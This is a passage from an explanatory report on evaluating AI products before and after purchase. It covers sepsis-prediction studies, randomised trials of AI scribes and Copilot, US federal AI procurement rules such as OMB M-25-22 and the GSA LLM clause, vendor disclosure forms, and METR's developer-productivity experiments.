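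These figures use Sepsis-3, a definition common in research and the one the group had used to train the model. Dutta and colleagues also scored the same predictions against the US government's definitions for hospital quality reporting and for surveillance.

| Definition | Share of encounters with sepsis | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| Quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

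The model's output was the same in all three rows, so a hospital should choose a definition before the trial, based on what it wants the alerts for.

The mix of patients matters at least as much. In about two thirds of the encounters, the patient went home from the emergency department, and very few of these patients had sepsis. A model can fairly easily score a sprained ankle lower than a failing kidney. The AUC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. A hospital that wants alerts on its wards should look at the lower figure.

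Dutta and colleagues conclude that the new version, unlike the old one, did not perform significantly worse when they counted only predictions made before treatment. That holds for predictions made before orders for blood cultures or antibiotics. But when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate test, the AUC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Leakage may not explain the whole drop, because a measure that combines sensitivity with positive predictive value improved at the same time, so this analysis may have covered a sicker group of patients. Still, the result leaves more doubt than their conclusion suggests.

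Tufts Medicine, also in Massachusetts, ran the new version silently in the same year without tuning it. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated its predictions for 31,951 hospitalisations in two ways. The usual way gives each patient a single score, which was the highest in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. This gave an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for each true one. The researchers then took the highest score of the previous two hours at each hour of a stay and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one.

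The second method is closer to what a nurse experiences, because it counts the false alarms that a patient sets off days before developing sepsis. But 0.62 is probably too low as a general figure. Wong and colleagues got 0.75 to 0.85 when they scored individual predictions with a 12-hour window, and Dutta and colleagues got 0.84 with an eight-hour window. The hospitals in both studies had tuned the model. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated the AUC separately for each hour and averaged the results, which leaves out any accuracy the model gains by scoring patients higher soon after they arrive, when most sepsis occurs.

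The Tufts team also tested muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after the first one, a common remedy for too many alerts. The AUC dropped to 0.53, barely above chance, probably because an early false alarm silences a correct one later. Wong and colleagues, who recommend muting, found that it greatly reduced the number of alerts but did not make the remaining ones more accurate. A hospital that plans to mute alerts should therefore include the muting in its silent trial.

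A silent trial is much easier to run before the product goes live. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently side by side, but their hospitals already relied on the alerts to care for patients. Once staff see alerts, the alerts can change the outcomes that researchers use to score them. The Sepsis-3 definition requires a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts a doctor to order both can make the patient more likely to meet the definition and the alert more likely to count as correct. But if an alert leads to early treatment that prevents organ failure, the patient never meets the definition, and a useful alert counts as a false alarm. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates did not change after the switch, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

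A silent trial can also compare rival products on the same patients. A trial registration reposted by Syfrah describes a plan to run three sepsis algorithms in the background at Emory's emergency departments and find the most accurate and useful one. But a silent trial can't show that a product helps anyone, because nobody acts on its predictions.

### Limited rollouts

The next step is to switch the product on in a few wards. The hospital can then see whether nurses respond to alerts, how long each alert takes, and whether staff start to ignore them after a month. It can also stop quickly if something goes wrong.

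A rollout is much weaker evidence that a product helps patients, especially if the hospital only compares results before and after. In response to the first Michigan study, Epic cited research at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked its system to a 4 percent reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. In a before-and-after study of an alert based on the original model, the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44 percent. Dutta and colleagues consider that study prone to bias because it identified patients from billing codes, and because staff who are thinking about sepsis may diagnose mild cases more often.

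For example, suppose a hospital diagnoses sepsis in 100 patients a year and 20 of them die. After it introduces an alert, staff also diagnose 25 milder cases they would previously have recorded as ordinary infections, and all 25 patients survive. The death rate falls from 20 to 16 percent, even though 20 patients still die.

### Randomised trials and the case of AI scribes

A hospital can avoid this problem by deciding at random which patients, staff or wards get the product. Both groups then go through the same winter, staff shortages and awareness campaigns. But a single hospital may take years to collect enough cases. MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital in Cleveland, had 1,850 sepsis cases that the model could score in just over a year, and 9 percent of those patients died in hospital. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in that death rate from 9 to 7 percent, the hospital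 would need about 5,800 cases, which would take more than three years. Randomising whole wards would take even longer.

Trials are far easier when they measure something that happens many times a day, such as writing a note. AI scribes record a consultation and draft the doctor's note, which the doctor then corrects. Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to one of three groups. One group got Microsoft's DAX Copilot, another got its rival Nabla, and the third carried on as usual. The trial lasted two months, from November 2024 to January 2025, and the record system logged how long each doctor spent writing notes.

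Compared with the control group, doctors with Nabla cut their time per note by 9.5 percent (95 percent confidence interval 1.8 to 17.2 percent). Those with DAX cut it by 1.7 percent, which could easily be chance. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* gives the times in seconds. The Nabla group's average time per note fell by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds before the trial to 3 minutes 49 seconds during it. But the control group, which had no scribe, also got 18 seconds faster. The scribe therefore probably saved about 23 seconds per note, or less than eight minutes a day for a doctor who writes 20 notes. Without a control group, a hospital would have credited Nabla with all 41 seconds.

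Doctors used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so the saving may have been larger for the notes that a scribe drafted. A hospital paying for a licence for every doctor still needs the average saving over all visits, including those where the doctor didn't use the scribe.

Both groups with scribes reported less burnout and a lighter workload than the control group, even though the DAX group had saved hardly any measurable time. The trial's published summary does not include doctors' own estimates of the time they saved. A study at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026), compared such estimates with the system's logs. It surveyed 252 doctors who had chosen to use a scribe made by another company, Ambience. Of these, 86.5 percent thought the scribe had reduced their documentation time, but the size of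 the reduction they reported had no statistically significant association with the change in the logs.

The doctors may still have been right that they saved time. In the logs, average documentation time fell from 22.2 to 17.3 minutes per scheduled hour, although the study had no control group, so some of that drop might have happened anyway. The doctors' impressions were also weakly related to the logs. The study's model predicts that 31 percent of doctors with no measured change would report a significant saving, compared with 43 percent of those who saved 20 minutes per hour. But a buyer could not have used the survey to tell which doctors were saving time. The study suggests that a scribe may feel faster because doctors no longer have to remember what the patient said. That is a real benefit, but it does not free up appointments, and a hospital could cancel it out by booking extra patients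 based on a survey.

Larger observational data show similar results. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* describes a study that compared more than 1,800 clinicians who used scribes with 6,770 who did not. TechTarget reports that scribe use was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation, compared with some claims of about an hour a day. Consultant360 summarises another randomised trial, in which a scribe reduced exhaustion but did not significantly increase doctors' professional fulfilment.

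The UCLA trial provided less evidence about safety. Doctors reported that the notes "occasionally" contained clinically significant errors, most often omissions or wrong pronouns, and there was one mild safety event in the roughly 15,000 visits that the two scribes handled between them. That is compatible with a true rate as high as about one in 3,200 visits, and the trial would have counted only events that somebody noticed. Omissions are easy to overlook because the doctor has to remember what the note left out.

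### Monitoring after updates

A product that passed its tests can get worse when the vendor updates it, or when the hospital's laboratory, patients or treatment habits change. Dutta and colleagues recalculated the sepsis model's AUC every week for nearly six months and found no drift, but nobody changed the model during that time.

A hospital that upgrades from Epic's first version to its second needs a new alert threshold. Michigan had used a threshold of 6 with the first version. With the second, the threshold that caught 60 percent of cases was 14 there and between 29 and 37 at the other three health systems. At Mass General Brigham, even a threshold of 9 flagged a fifth of all encounters, so a hospital that upgraded and kept its old setting could expect a very large number of alerts. Before switching, it can run the new version on recent records, or silently alongside the old one, and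 use the results to choose a threshold.

Monitoring catches missed sepsis cases only if the hospital counts cases independently of the alerts. Even then, the count shows only that performance has changed. Staff still have to find out whether the cause is the software, the data or the patients.

Someone also has to act on the results. In August 2025, four years after the first Michigan study, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, according to figures from Epic that Wong and colleagues cite. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

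### Hospitals that cannot run their own tests

Wong and colleagues say that health systems commonly introduce sepsis prediction tools without testing them internally. The published tests come mostly from university hospitals and large groups, which employ statisticians and engineers who can run them. The editorial on the first Michigan study urged health systems to support data scientists as they support the clinicians who adapt national guidelines to local patients, but a small rural hospital may not be able to afford even one data scientist.

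A hospital may also have too few patients for a useful test. The Mass General Brigham trial included two critical access hospitals, the US category for small, mostly rural ones. Together they had 102 cases of sepsis in nearly six months by the Sepsis-3 definition, and 19 by the definition for quality reporting. If one of them had 50 cases and the model caught 30, the model's true sensitivity could be from about 46 to 72 percent. That hospital would have about two cases a week, too few for weekly monitoring, while the whole group had more than 240 a week.

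A shared testing laboratory could hold records from many hospitals, test each product once and publish the results. This would spare small hospitals the cost of testing and give them results from a larger sample than they could collect themselves. The laboratory could also use one definition of sepsis for every product, so that vendors could not each choose a convenient one.

Test results may not transfer from one site to another. In the study by Wong and colleagues, a hospital with patients like Michigan's that used Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught far fewer than 60 percent of its cases. Local tuning makes the problem worse, because a laboratory would test a version of the model that no hospital uses.

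But the ranking of the two versions did transfer. The second version beat the first at all four systems and at every threshold, so a laboratory at any one of them could have correctly told the other three which version to use, though not what threshold to set or how many alerts to expect. A small hospital could reasonably rely on a shared laboratory to choose between products, then run the chosen product silently for a few months to set the threshold. Counting alerts takes far fewer patients than measuring sensitivity, because the software produces a score for nearly everyone.

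Hospitals can also share a method instead of their data. The four health systems in that study agreed on a definition and a set of measures, ran the analysis separately and pooled only the results, without sharing patient records. A group of small hospitals could do the same and share one statistician, though each would still have too few cases to learn much about the product's sensitivity on its own patients.

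## What do government purchasing rules require?

A national government can make access for testing a condition of sale, whereas a hospital has to negotiate it with the vendor. The US government has begun to do this through a budget office memorandum issued in April 2025 and a contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. Both help federal agencies test AI products on their own cases, though many of the duties are qualified. The memorandum does not cover state and local governments, which bought the weapons scanners and licence-plate cameras described earlier. Many of these governments rely on forms that vendors fill in.

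### Why agencies ask to see the product

An agency that scores bidders on written proposals may reward good proposal writing, because a company with experienced writers can describe a mediocre product better than a small firm describes an excellent one. Asking every bidder to demonstrate its product reduces that advantage. But bidders who know the tasks in advance can tune a system to complete them once, as Garvin did with the 1954 translation program.

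In a timed exercise, the agency gives every bidder the same unfamiliar problem and a few hours to build a solution while officials watch. This makes it harder for bidders to rehearse the answer or show only the best of several attempts.

One exercise is still a small sample. In the earlier example of a product that succeeds on either 90 or 30 percent of routine tasks, a buyer who watched one random run could identify the correct rate 80 percent of the time. Using three tasks and requiring at least two successes would raise that to 88 percent. The result also depends on who takes part, and a bidder may send its best engineers to the exercise but assign others to the contract. Timed exercises therefore suit buying custom software better than buying a finished product, which the agency can test directly.

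### The budget office's memorandum

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal spending, set out rules for agencies' AI purchases in memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025). The rules apply to contracts for which an agency invited bids on or after 30 September 2025, and to older contracts that it renews or extends after that date.

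Under the memorandum, agencies researching the market should seek demonstrations and tests that closely match real working conditions, including the use of their own networks. This addresses easier conditions, one of the five ways a demonstration can differ from ordinary use. The memorandum does not specify who chooses the cases, so a vendor could still choose thirty obvious fractures for a demonstration in a realistic clinic.

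When comparing bids, agencies "must, to the greatest extent practicable, test proposed solutions" before choosing one. They should also consider setting up a test environment on government systems, which can prevent the vendor's staff from seeing the test cases.

The contract must let the agency evaluate the product regularly after the purchase, for example every quarter. For an independent evaluation, the agency must use data it has defined itself, and the vendor must provide enough access and time. The agency may let the vendor run the tests instead, but it must then monitor them closely and ask for detailed results.

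| | Strength of the rule | Qualification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstrations in realistic scenarios | Should | Where practicable |
| Tests of proposed products before the award | Must | To the greatest extent practicable |
| Contract right to evaluate the product regularly | Must | Where applicable |
| Agency's own data in independent evaluations | Must | Only if the agency runs such an evaluation |
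| Test data that the vendor cannot access | Should | None |
| Vendor tests detailed enough to verify or reproduce | Must | If practicable |
| No ban on sharing test methods and results internally | Must | Where applicable |
| Performance standards for new versions | Encouraged | None |

Qualifications such as "practicable" matter most before the purchase, when the agency can still decline to buy. The memorandum does not define the word or require officials to record why they skipped a test, so an agency that is short of time can buy based on a demonstration. The firmer duties begin after the agency signs the contract, when changing products costs more.

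The rules recommend, but do not require, that agencies keep the test data from the vendor. They also allow the vendor to do the testing, which is an even weaker safeguard because a test may use easy cases even if the agency can reproduce it.

The memorandum suggests how often to test but not how many cases to use. Suppose a product makes errors on 5 percent of cases, and an agency tests 100 cases each quarter and flags a problem if it finds ten or more errors. If an update doubles the error rate to 10 percent, the agency has only a 55 percent chance of flagging the change in the next check. With 400 cases and a threshold of 29 errors, the chance is about 97 percent. Either test would wrongly flag an unchanged product about 3 percent of the time.

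The memorandum also strongly encourages agencies to base contracts on measured performance, and tells those considering financial incentives to make sure the measures match the results they want. The measure in New York's ShotSpotter contract did not match the results the city wanted, because false alarms could raise the company's score.

Contracts must not stop agencies from "internally disclosing" how the vendor tests or what the tests found. "Internally" clearly excludes the public, but it is unclear whether it includes other federal agencies. The memorandum also directed the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that other agencies can buy through, to create an online library about buying AI for the executive branch. The memorandum's examples of what to share there include contract language and negotiated prices, but not test results. A city considering the same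 product could not learn anything through the disclosure rule or the library unless an agency chose to publish.

### What the memorandum leaves out

M-25-22 does not apply to the intelligence agencies or to AI bought as part of a national security system. It also excludes most AI bought for research, and AI that a contractor chooses to use while doing other work.

The exemption for "common commercial products", such as word processors, is harder to apply. An agency has to decide whether the product is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial uses other than AI. A word processor that suggests spellings is probably exempt, unless the agency is buying it mainly for its AI features. The distinction is sensible, but vendors keep adding AI features to ordinary office software, and an agency may come to depend on a feature it never tested because the product was exempt when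 the agency bought it.

### The General Services Administration's clause

GSA's clause covers large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots, and gives the government the right to test them itself. The clause would not cover a weapons scanner or the original Epic sepsis model, though the memorandum could still apply to a federal agency buying either one.

GSA issued the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March. Under that draft, the government could run automated tests at any time, using its own questions, on the system "as deployed and configured for government users". That wording matters because a vendor can demonstrate a model through one interface and supply it through another, with different settings and filters. The contractor also had to provide the tools for testing the live system.

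In June, GSA asked for comments on a revised draft in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). It then adopted the final text as a "class deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that it can use before formal rulemaking. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), contracting officers could use the clause immediately and add it to existing contracts.

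| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI covered | Any AI supplied or used under the contract | LLMs that process government data | LLM products that the government is buying |
| Government's own automated tests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contractor's duty on truthfulness | Commercial efforts to ensure neutral, truthful answers | Ensure neutral, truthful answers | Reasonable efforts towards accurate, objective answers |
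| Government may suspend use | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Contractor's share of removal costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs | Up to a cap set for each contract | Up to 25% of the affected order |

The right to test remained through both revisions, but the contractor's duty to help with the tests became weaker. The March draft said that the contractor "must provide" testing tools. The final clause requires the contractor to make "best efforts" to provide them, according to Zava's blog post *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026). A contractor that tries and fails may therefore have met its obligation, and an agency without a working interface would have to enter its questions by hand. Zava sensibly advises private buyers who copy the clause to try the testing process during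 a pilot.

GSA's final AI contract clause can cover some products that M-25-22 exempts. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, it covers document and productivity tools if an LLM is a material feature and handles government data. The clause does not apply when a contractor uses an LLM only in its internal systems.

Wiley also notes that the clause overrides conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts by clicking a button. If a vendor's standard terms forbid customers to run benchmarks, the government's right to test should prevail. A ban on publishing the results might still apply, because a vendor could argue that it does not conflict with the right to run the tests.

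The records that the clause requires could help agencies check demonstrations for hidden help and substituted versions. According to Zava, the contractor must provide a summary of the system's recorded steps, including which model handled a request and when human reviewers had access. An agency could use this to see whether a cheaper model was answering some of its questions. But the requirement covers only what the system records, and the clause includes a warning that the summary does not faithfully explain the model's reasoning.

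### Objections from contractors

Many companies that sell AI to the government are integrators, which build a product around a model from another company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. In *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the Coalition for Government Procurement, an association of federal contractors, wrote that model companies generally do not disclose how their models work internally or how they test them, and that contractors cannot force them to. This was the association's main complaint about the paperwork in the March draft.

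The association, writing as the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, repeated the objection in August in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). It argued that an integrator can document its own settings and check samples of the output, but cannot hand over test methods it does not have or give notice of model changes it has not been told about. The large model companies sell on standard terms and do not sign separate assurances for each government contract. The association suggested that GSA negotiate with those companies directly and publish a list of the ones it accepts.

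This is a strong objection to making integrators supply the model company's documents, but a weak one to government testing. An agency can ask a model questions and score the answers without knowing how it works, just as hospitals tested Epic's second sepsis model without its code. If anything, the contractors' argument makes the government's own tests more important. The June draft's exception for trade secrets, described in Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), does too, because a vendor can use it to withhold documents that an agency might otherwise have relied on.

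Contractors also objected to the political content of the tests. All three versions let the government check for "unsolicited ideological content" along with bias, truthfulness and safety. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, compare the first two drafts. Under the June draft, the government had to reveal its test questions only if it cited biased AI as the reason for acting against a contractor. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement asked GSA to replace terms such as "neutral" and "ideological dogmas" with testable criteria.

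The final clause drops most of that language but keeps the government's right to test for ideological content. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) that she did not know exactly what the phrase means. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, thought the final version was much less harmful than the drafts but still left some room for officials to put political pressure on vendors.

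The government can disclose its criteria while keeping its questions secret to stop vendors from tuning their products to the test. If the criteria are secret or vague, an official can decide what counts as a failure after seeing the answers. The final clause makes this problem worse by letting the government suspend a product at any time, whether or not it has failed a test.

Other objections concerned cost and scope. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had major objections to the June draft, including to its possible exclusion of open-source AI. The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed several of the June changes but asked for a phased introduction and less paperwork. GSA accepted some of the criticism. For example, contractors no longer have to pass the rules on foreign control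 down to the makers of fully open models.

### When the vendor replaces the model

A test result can become out of date when the vendor replaces the model. Under the clause, a contractor must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the old and new models side by side for at least 30 days after a major update and 15 days after a minor one. During that time, the agency can compare the two on the same cases.

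The agency may get less time if another company controls the model. An integrator must then pass on the model company's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the replacement once it is available. In a recent example given by Zava, Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. An integrator that took the full five business days would have told its customers on 7 October, leaving them 54 days to test the recommended replacement.

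Buyers also need to check who controls their testing tools. OpenAI had scheduled its Evals dashboard, which customers could use to test models, to shut down on the same day in November. An agency that had built its tests there would have had to move them while comparing models.

A vendor can also change a model without changing its name. The clause requires the contractor to give notice within seven days of identifying a change that makes answers materially less truthful, weakens safeguards or degrades performance. The notice therefore comes after the change, and only if the contractor detects it. The contractors' association says an integrator often learns of changes only if the model company publishes release notes. An agency that regularly reruns a secret set of prompts may therefore spot a change before its contractor does.

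### Forms that vendors fill in

A small city may have neither the staff to run such tests nor the bargaining power to demand them. It can more easily ask the vendor to fill in a form. One of the most widely used forms in the United States is the AI FactSheet, which has 23 open-ended questions on topics such as the system's data, evaluation and performance. It comes from the GovAI Coalition, a group of state and local governments formed in 2023, and more than 300 public bodies have used it.

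In *Disclosure or Marketing* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues examined how well the forms work. The researchers, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, reviewed 39 FactSheets submitted by October 2025 and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies. They found that the forms often lacked the detail about design and evaluation that a government would need to make a decision.

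This is partly because governments want to assess risks or check that a product complies with their rules, while vendors often treat the FactSheet as marketing or a minor obligation. Many completed forms are public, so competitors can read them, and honestly describing a product's weaknesses may lose the vendor a sale or create a legal risk. The coalition reviews the forms mainly for completeness, not accuracy. Evolv could have truthfully reported its 2.84 out of 3 from the stadium test on a form like this without mentioning the knives that its scanner missed.

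The study covers only a small share of the hundreds of vendors that have used the form. Some vendors may have completed it mainly because the coalition requires it for membership. On the other hand, the reviewers were experts in AI evaluation, so an ordinary purchasing official would probably learn less from the same answers.

Kuehnert and colleagues argue that a FactSheet can still start a conversation and build a shared understanding, provided that the buyer follows it with questions, tests or an outside evaluation. This seems right, because even a vague answer gives an official something to ask about. If a vendor writes that its product is 95 percent accurate, the official can ask how many cases it was tested on, who chose them and whether the same version is for sale. But a busy office may file the completed form and consider the product checked.

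Kuehnert and colleagues mention the World Economic Forum and IEEE, the engineers' association that developed the purchasing standard IEEE 3119-2025, among the groups that have promoted similar disclosure schemes. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring providers of "high-risk" systems to document their main design choices, although an amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for such systems to December 2027 and August 2028. This legal duty doesn't depend on each buyer's bargaining power, so it should help small cities most. But a provider can document its design thoroughly without showing how well the product will work on a particular city's cases.

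## How should a field trial be designed?

A field trial can show how a product will perform in a buyer's own office, which a completed form cannot. The system is used for a limited time in real working conditions, and its results are measured against a comparison. Many pilots leave out the comparison, and some could not produce a bad result however poor the product was. New York's subway pilot of weapons scanners, for instance, had no way of detecting when a scanner missed a gun.

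### Pilots that cannot fail

If an office tries a product without first measuring how long the work takes, nobody can tell at the end whether the work got faster, so the organisers ask the users whether they liked it. The users are often volunteers, who tend to be keener on new technology than their colleagues and better at making it work. An engineer from the vendor may be in the room to help if they struggle, but won't be there after the sale.

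If nobody has written down what result would stop the purchase, the organisers can treat almost any result as encouraging. They can read heavy use as a sign of demand and light use as a sign that staff need more training. An official who championed the product and hopes that it works can do this in good faith.

### An invented trial in a benefits office

A county benefits office has 48 caseworkers who each handle eight claims a day, or about 96,000 a year in total. A vendor offers software that reads applicants' payslips, bank statements and tenancy agreements and fills in the claim record. The software costs $320,000 a year, and the vendor promises it will cut staff time per claim by 30 percent.

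The office starts with a baseline from its case system, which logged an average of 50 minutes of work per claim over the previous eight weeks. Staff time costs $40 an hour, so the software has to save five minutes per claim to pay for itself.

The office then draws lots among the caseworkers, including any who dislike the idea. Half get the software for 12 weeks, and the other half carry on as before. The case system hands out claims in turn, so no supervisor can give one group the simple ones. If a caseworker gives up on the software and types in a bank statement by hand, the claim still counts towards the software group's average, because the office would be paying for the licence anyway. The vendor may train people during the first two weeks, and results from those weeks are left out. After that, its staff leave and caseworkers call the ordinary helpline.

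An office that has to give everyone the product can randomly choose the order in which teams start using it. For example, four of its 12 teams could start each month, and the office could compare them with the teams still waiting. This staggered design is weaker than randomly assigning 48 caseworkers individually, because 12 teams provide less information and there is nobody left to compare with once the last teams start.

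If the trial measured only speed, software that quickly filled in the wrong income would score well. Senior staff therefore recheck 600 randomly chosen decisions from each group, without knowing which group made them.

Before the trial, the office and the vendor agree on a pass mark in writing. Caseworkers' average times drift from one period to the next even without new software. If that drift has a standard deviation of six minutes, the difference between two groups of 24 has a margin of error of about 3.5 minutes at 95 percent confidence. The office adds this to the five-minute break-even point and sets the pass mark at 8.5 minutes. Software that saved the promised 15 minutes would almost certainly pass, and software that only broke even would pass about one time in forty. But software that saved seven minutes, and so was worth buying, would fail about four times in five. A larger trial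 would reduce that risk.

The agreement also caps the software group's error rate at two percentage points above the other group's. The office will stop the trial early if the rechecks show people wrongly losing benefits. Nobody may declare success early, because an average that passes the mark in week four can fall back by week ten. An exit clause in the contract lets the office leave without a fee if the software misses either mark.

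At the end, the software group averages 44 minutes per claim and the other group 47, a difference of three minutes with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.5 to 6.5. The rechecks find 33 errors in the software group's 600 decisions and 30 in the other group's. Four in five of the caseworkers with the software want to keep it. During the trial, the office also introduced a shorter claim form, which saved both groups about three minutes. Without a comparison group, the office would have seen only a drop from 50 minutes to 44, enough to justify the price. At three minutes saved per claim, buying the software would lose the office $128,000 a year, so the office uses the exit clause.

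With this much drift, about three of the 24 caseworkers would appear to save at least ten minutes per claim even if the software helped everyone equally. The vendor might point to the three who did and offer licences just for people like them. This trial doesn't show that such people benefit more, but the office can test the idea in another one.

### Two trials of Microsoft Copilot

From October to December 2024, 12 UK public bodies gave 20,000 employees licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reported that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 bodies, also ran its own evaluation over the same months, with 1,000 licences, but measured different things. Its report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot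 Pilot* (2025), found no robust evidence that time savings had improved productivity.

The 26-minute figure came from a survey question near the end of the trial. Users picked a range for the time they saved each day, from under five minutes to over an hour. The Government Digital Service averaged the midpoints, counting the top range as 60 minutes. To answer, users had to guess how long their day's work would have taken without Copilot.

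The 7,115 people who replied were probably keener on Copilot than those who did not. Only 2 percent of them had not used it at all, while about a fifth of all licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. If everyone who did not reply saved nothing, the average saving across all 20,000 licences would be about nine minutes.

The Department for Business and Trade asked its licence holders to keep a diary for a week. For each task, they recorded how long it took with Copilot and estimated how long it would have taken without it. They also noted whether they had used the output and whether they would have done the task without Copilot. If they had discarded the output or would not otherwise have done the task, the evaluators counted the time spent as a loss. This adjustment cut the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6, and turned a saving of 1.5 hours on generating an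 image into a loss of half an hour. It is rather harsh, since a summary of a meeting nobody would otherwise have minuted may be useful, but it accounts for extra work that the cross-government question left out.

Even so, the two trials roughly agree on the time saved. Multiplying the department's adjusted saving for each task by the number of times people reported that task gives about 610 hours across 300 diaries, or roughly 25 minutes per person per working day. Both trials' figures depend on users' guesses and overrepresent keen users. In the department's trial, volunteers held about 70 percent of the licences but returned 82 percent of the diaries.

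The department also asked whether the saved minutes had led to anything. Colleagues without licences had noticed no improvement in productivity, although the evaluators spoke to only six of them. Some users said they spent the time on more strategic work, and others on training or a lunchtime walk. The department says that it had limited data on productivity, which was not a key aim of the evaluation. The evaluation therefore found no gain in productivity but could not rule one out.

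The evaluators also watched 11 people do short tasks, six with Copilot and five without. A second analyst scored the results without knowing who had used Copilot.

| | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot (out of 5) | Accuracy without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4 |
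| Making slides | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |

With so few people, one unusually slow or careless participant could reverse the result in a row. Even so, the slides show the danger of measuring only speed. Copilot users finished them nearly eight minutes sooner, but their slides were much less accurate. In the cross-government survey, presentations counted as a saving of 19 minutes.

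The Department for Work and Pensions, another of the 12 bodies, evaluated Copilot with 3,549 staff. Smith, in *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction*, reports gains in efficiency, job satisfaction and "perceived work quality". The quality result is again the users' own view.

The Department for Business and Trade came close to running a randomised trial. It gave about 300 of its Copilot licences to a random sample of staff, stratified by grade and directorate. It could have measured Copilot's effect without relying on anyone's estimate by comparing the work records of these staff with those of people who were in the same draw but did not get a licence.

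### Developers who were slower but felt faster

A randomised trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, shows how wrong such guesses can be. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time.

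The researchers calculated the effect as the average time with AI allowed, divided by the average time without it, minus one. Tasks took 19 percent longer when developers could use AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent longer. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and after finishing they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. Outside experts also predicted a reduction, with economists forecasting 39 percent and machine learning specialists 38 percent.

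The developers had to list their tasks before the coin flip because AI can inflate other measures of output, such as lines of code or the number of changes. A developer using AI may write longer code that does the same thing, or split one change into several, which would raise these counts even if no more work got done.

The developers also recorded their own working times, and people can note when they start and stop a task, so the trial does not show that all self-reports are worthless. The developers misjudged how much longer or shorter the same task would have taken under the other condition. Users in both Copilot trials were asked for the same kind of estimate.

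The 19 percent figure is weak evidence about current tools. Becker and colleagues warned that later models might speed up the same developers, and that AI might already help in other settings. The developers in the trial knew their projects unusually well, so an AI assistant had less to add.

### Why METR had to change the experiment

In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. According to METR (2026), ten of the original developers now took 18 percent less time to finish tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The 47 new developers took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

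METR considers these results unreliable and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. The cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Among those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The experiment therefore tended to miss the people and tasks that AI helped most.

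The invented benefits office has less of this problem, because the public submits the claims and caseworkers cannot hold any back. Caseworkers without the software could still put off difficult claims, so the office should count unfinished claims in both groups.

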